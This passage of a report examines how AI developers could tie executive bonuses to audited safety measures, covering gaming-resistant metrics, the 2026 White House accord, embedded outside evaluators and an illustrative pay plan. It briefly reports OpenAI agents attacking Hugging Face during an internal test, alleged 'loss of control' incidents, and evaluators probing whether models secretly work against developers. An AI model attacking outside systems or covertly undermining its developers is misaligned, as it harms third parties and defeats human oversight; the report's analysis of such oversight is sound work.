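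In the paper's worked example, the software scores one version of a harmful post at 0.85 and an equivalent version at 0.10. If the limit is an average of 0.10, the platform can meet it by showing only the second version. Its measured score is then 0.10, but its true harm is 1.00, the maximum.

Their repair is to sort posts into published groups of equivalent versions and give every post the highest score of any version in its group. Swapping versions then achieves nothing. Whatever the platform does,

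true harm ≤ measured score / α + η.

α is the lowest of the harmful groups' highest scores. η is the largest share of recommendations that could involve posts the auditor has labelled wrongly. In the worked case, α is 0.85 and there are no labelling errors, so a measured score of 0.20 guarantees that true harm is at most 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. The platform's most profitable strategy produces harm of 0.074. If each version kept its own score, 0.10 would replace α, and the same measured score would guarantee only that harm is at most 2, which is useless on a scale that ends at 1.

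Burnat and Davidson also tried the repair on 500 sets of invented posts with a limit of 0.20. On average, it cut harm under the platform's most profitable strategy from 1.00 to 0.116. The platform's benefit fell from 0.887 to 0.684, so the platform would have a reason to resist the change.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor fixes the groups in advance and knows how often labels could be wrong for any individual version. A low average error rate isn't enough, because the platform can concentrate on the versions with wrong labels. Burnat and Davidson use synthetic data and leave out platforms that invent new versions or lobby to change the rules. AI developers are harder to control in both respects, since they can retrain a model after seeing a test and often write the rules themselves.

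The idea can still improve AI tests. Testers could ask for the same harmful help in many ways and score the model on its worst answer. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests already does roughly this, passing a model only if it withstands every attack in a series. If UK AISI's testers had decided beforehand that both wordings described the same situation, the result of their test would be the 12% failure rate from the vaguer instructions.

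However, the formula only gives an upper limit on harm, so it doesn't by itself prove that harm has fallen. If the measured score drops from 0.40 to 0.20, the ceiling on true harm falls from 0.47 to 0.235. True harm could still have risen from 0.10 to 0.20, if much of the earlier score came from harmless posts that the software had rated as dangerous. To certify that harm fell, the auditor also needs evidence that it was previously above the new ceiling. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a gate, which allows a bonus only if harm is below a set level, than to a payout scale, which pays more as harm falls.

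### A weight, a gate or neither

| Measure | Best use in a pay plan | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Neither | A high score should trigger stronger safeguards, without affecting pay directly |
| Alignment tests | Gate | Outsiders choose new tests and score the worst result |
| Rate of blocked misuse | Small weight | Testers use new attacks, and refusals of harmless requests don't rise |
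| Number of incidents | Neither | Concealing an incident cancels part of the bonus |
| Time to fix known faults | Small weight | The average includes open faults, and someone retests the repairs |
| Releases with safety work finished | Gate | The board fixes the list in advance and includes internal use |
| Money or computing power spent on safety | Neither | The board sets any minimum in the budget |

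Measures of AI safety should carry little weight in executive pay because even the better ones cover only part of safety, and a large bonus tied to them would draw effort away from the rest.

A gate needs a rule for uncertain results. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), an unreviewed proposal for licensing AI systems, would require a system to pass on every dimension separately, so that a good score on one couldn't make up for a bad score on another. For critical uses, the system would have to pass even at the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. Astra failed 2 of 500 runs, a rate of 0.4%, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. If the limit were 1%, Astra would fail under the rule for critical uses even though its measured rate is below the limit.

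Strict limits on failure rates take many test runs to verify. Even if a model never fails during testing, it takes about 300 runs to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

A gate also gives executives a strong reason to keep testing until the model passes. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The committee should fix the number of runs before testing begins and count all of them, including those that staff later describe as practice.

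## Independent audit of AI safety claims as a basis for pay

If a bonus depends on a safety test, someone other than the executive has to confirm how many times staff ran it and the result each time. No leading AI developer discloses a bonus that would need such a check. But in autumn 2026 several developers agreed, for other reasons, to let outsiders examine their safety work. A compensation committee could use what those outsiders find.

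### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats
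- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

None of these terms concerns executive pay. The board committee could pass the auditor's reports to the directors who set bonuses, but the accord doesn't require it to. Microsoft, which bases part of its executives' pay on security, did not sign the accord.

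The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both report good results after testing quite different things.

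Illinois will require safety audits starting in 2028, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. A compulsory audit would be more useful for setting pay than a voluntary one, because executives couldn't cancel it in a year when they expected bad results.

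### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic moved first, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits.

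Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

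Redactions would be less of a problem when deciding a bonus, because directors can read confidential evidence first, but shareholders would still have to trust the directors' account of that evidence.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo, for example, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

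If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

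When pay depends on the audit, the limits on an evaluator's conversations with staff matter more than the limits on publication. An evaluator can find out from computer records whether staff finished a test before they launched a model. But to learn that they rushed the test, the evaluator would probably need to talk to someone who was there, and that person may keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation.

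### What a full audit would involve

Eight months before the pledges, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, described a much more thorough system. Auditors would verify what leading developers claim about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against the company's own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would look at four kinds of risk:

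- people misusing a model, for instance to carry out cyberattacks
- a model doing something its developers and users didn't intend
- theft of, or tampering with, models and sensitive data
- harm that develops through people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm.

The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and the way managers make safety decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an audit limited to public products would not have covered that test. A full audit could reasonably include the executive pay plan, since a large bonus for launching quickly may affect safety decisions.

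Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, these levels differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for leading developers |
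| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses company-wide risks | Recommended as the next goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Such an audit can show that a company's evidence doesn't support its claims, but it could miss a fabricated test record. A bonus gives an executive a reason to fabricate one, and nobody can yet carry out the kind of audit that would rule out fabrication.

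To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access to staff, the inner workings of models, training processes, and records of computing power and board decisions. A company could protect its most sensitive documents by showing them on site to only a few members of the audit team. The board would receive the full report and the public a redacted one. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. If a company retrained a model in March, January's conclusion might be out of date by the time the committee set the bonus in December.

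The proposal draws heavily on the history of financial audit. Brundage and colleagues use the collapses of Enron and Wirecard in accounting scandals to illustrate what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors will find it hard to avoid relying on a few clients because there are only a few leading developers. The suggested remedies include disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor. A new body would oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

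Financial audit also has an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors claim much less. A safety bonus labelled "audited" could mislead people in the same way as the UK's "audited" pay tables.

All this is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether such audits make AI safer. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if companies buy more audits. These are three of the four organisations OpenAI later chose. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that an auditor's independence affects what it reports, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model.

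### How to pay the evaluators

Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source exists yet, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

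METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies and relying on donations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It still depends on the companies for access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The prospect of a takeover can create a similar conflict, because an evaluator that hopes to be bought has good reason not to annoy the potential buyer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down.

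The conflict is stronger for a developer's own risk evaluators, who are often paid partly in shares. If they report a risk that delays a model, their shares may lose value. Some people who work on AI safety have therefore proposed paying evaluators entirely in cash.

Opponents of paying evaluators in cash instead of shares argue that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses money by doing so, and that colleagues listen more readily to someone who shares their stake in the company. But a test result should count regardless of who reports it, and a gate makes this easier because the board has already decided what follows from a failure. The change need not be expensive either. Replacing $600,000 of shares a year with cash for each of 50 evaluators would require $30m a year. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because the senior executives who approve a launch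 also judge its risks.

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks. It covers whether staff have incentives to keep the company's commitments. Paying evaluators in cash removes one incentive to break those commitments. A board that also wants to give executives a reason to keep them needs a plan like the following.

### An illustrative pay plan

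This example plan uses invented numbers. It is for an executive who is in charge of launching AI models and has a target bonus of $2m.

1. Ordinary company results, such as revenue, determine $1.8m of the target bonus. The other $200,000 depends on fixing faults.
2. The fault measure is the share of serious faults that engineers fix within 30 days of anyone first reporting them. A repair counts only if it passes a retest. The payout rises in a straight line from nothing at 60% to double at 100%, so each percentage point is worth $10,000.
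3. Before the year starts, a board committee lists the safety work that staff must finish before anyone uses a new model, inside or outside the company. If they put one model to use too early, the executive loses half of her whole bonus. A second violation costs her the rest.
4. The company pays half of what she earns at once and holds the other half for four years. If the evidence behind the bonus proves wrong, the company recalculates it and deducts the difference from the held money. If she knew the evidence was false, she forfeits the whole bonus and all the money still held from earlier years.
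5. The board committee chooses the outside evaluator and fixes its fee for three years. A second evaluator re-checks one launch in three, chosen at random and without notice.

In a good year, company results pay 110% of target, or $1.98m. Engineers fix 85% of serious faults on time, which pays 125%, or $250,000. All the launches meet the gate, so she earns a total of $2.23m.

If staff instead begin using one model six days before a required test ends, and all other results are the same, she earns half as much, $1,115,000.

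Errors may also be found after a year that looked good. If engineers recorded some faults late and actually fixed only 75% on time, the fault payment should have been $150,000, so the company deducts $100,000 from the held money. A false test record is more serious because it means she should have failed the gate.

| Case | Received at once | Received after four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $1,115,000 | $1,115,000 | $2,230,000 |
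| One launch fails the gate | $557,500 | $557,500 | $1,115,000 |
| Good year, but the fault figure was wrong | $1,115,000 | $1,015,000 | $2,130,000 |
| Good year, but one test record was false and she didn't know | $1,115,000 | $0 | $1,115,000 |
| Good year, but she knew the record was false | $1,115,000, which the company tries to recover | $0, and she loses held pay from earlier years | $0 if the company recovers the cash |

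The harsher rule for concealment is essential because an executive would otherwise lose nothing by hiding a failure. If the company took back only the overpayment, an executive who was caught would end up with $1,115,000, the same amount she would have earned by admitting the failure.

Under the harsher rule, suppose the company still holds $1,115,000 from each of the three previous years. If she admits the failure, she ends up with $4.46m, including that money. If she hides it successfully, she ends up with $5.575m. If she gets caught and the company can't recover the cash it has already paid her, she keeps $1.115m. With a chance p of exposure, hiding it pays on average when

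(1 − p) × 5.575 + p × 1.115 > 4.46,

which means when p is below 25%. Re-checking one launch in three is enough to deter her if the second evaluator would expose a false record more than three times out of four. Re-checking one in five would not be enough, even if the evaluator never missed one.

The plan is much weaker in her first year, when the company holds no earlier pay. Hiding a failure that year costs her nothing unless the company can recover the cash. Holding back her entire first bonus would help, but she would still gain on average from hiding a failure if the chance of exposure were below 50%.

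### Objections to the plan

A founder could ignore this bonus. Basu reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. For someone who owns 1% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a rise of less than 0.01% in the company's value would make up for the bonus lost by failing the gate.

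Applying the gate to unvested shares would strengthen the plan for hired executives but not for founders, so the plan better suits the executives who manage launches day to day. To restrain a founder, the board committee would need the power to stop a launch when the required work is unfinished. The accord makes such a committee responsible for making sure problems get fixed, but doesn't expressly give it the power to stop a launch.

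Companies can also rewrite their own safety rules. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since pausing alone could let a less careful company overtake it. But if bonuses had depended on the old pledge, executives would have benefited from weakening it.

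If company policy changes during the year, the board committee can still score the bonus against the original list. If a test stops working, the outside evaluator would have to agree that its replacement is at least as demanding. The board could still adopt a shorter list for the following year. Publishing the two lists side by side would make that embarrassing, but only a legal minimum would prevent it.

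Qualified evaluators are scarce, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with an employee's access also have to read as many documents as an employee does while designing their own tests.

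More funding is becoming available; METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months. A pay plan also needs far less expertise than a full audit. An accounting firm can check whether staff finished a test before they used a model, so specialists need only retest repairs and judge the quality of the tests. A company that launches ten models a year would need only three or four full re-checks. If it can't find anyone competent to do even those, it should not base pay on the results.

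Regulators should worry most about the objection that tying pay to safety claims will make the information they need less reliable. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing lawsuits already has a reason to record fewer incidents, and a bonus for a low count would give its executives another. Employees may also speak less freely to evaluators if an honest answer could halve their boss's bonus.

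For this reason, the plan leaves out incident counts and tests of dangerous abilities, and the committee should not base the bonus on anything employees tell evaluators in confidence. Engineers could still distort the fault measure by recording fewer faults or calling serious ones minor. The outside evaluator should therefore add the faults it finds itself and decide which faults are serious. If engineers all but stop reporting faults while the evaluator keeps finding serious ones, the committee should drop the measure and keep the gate.
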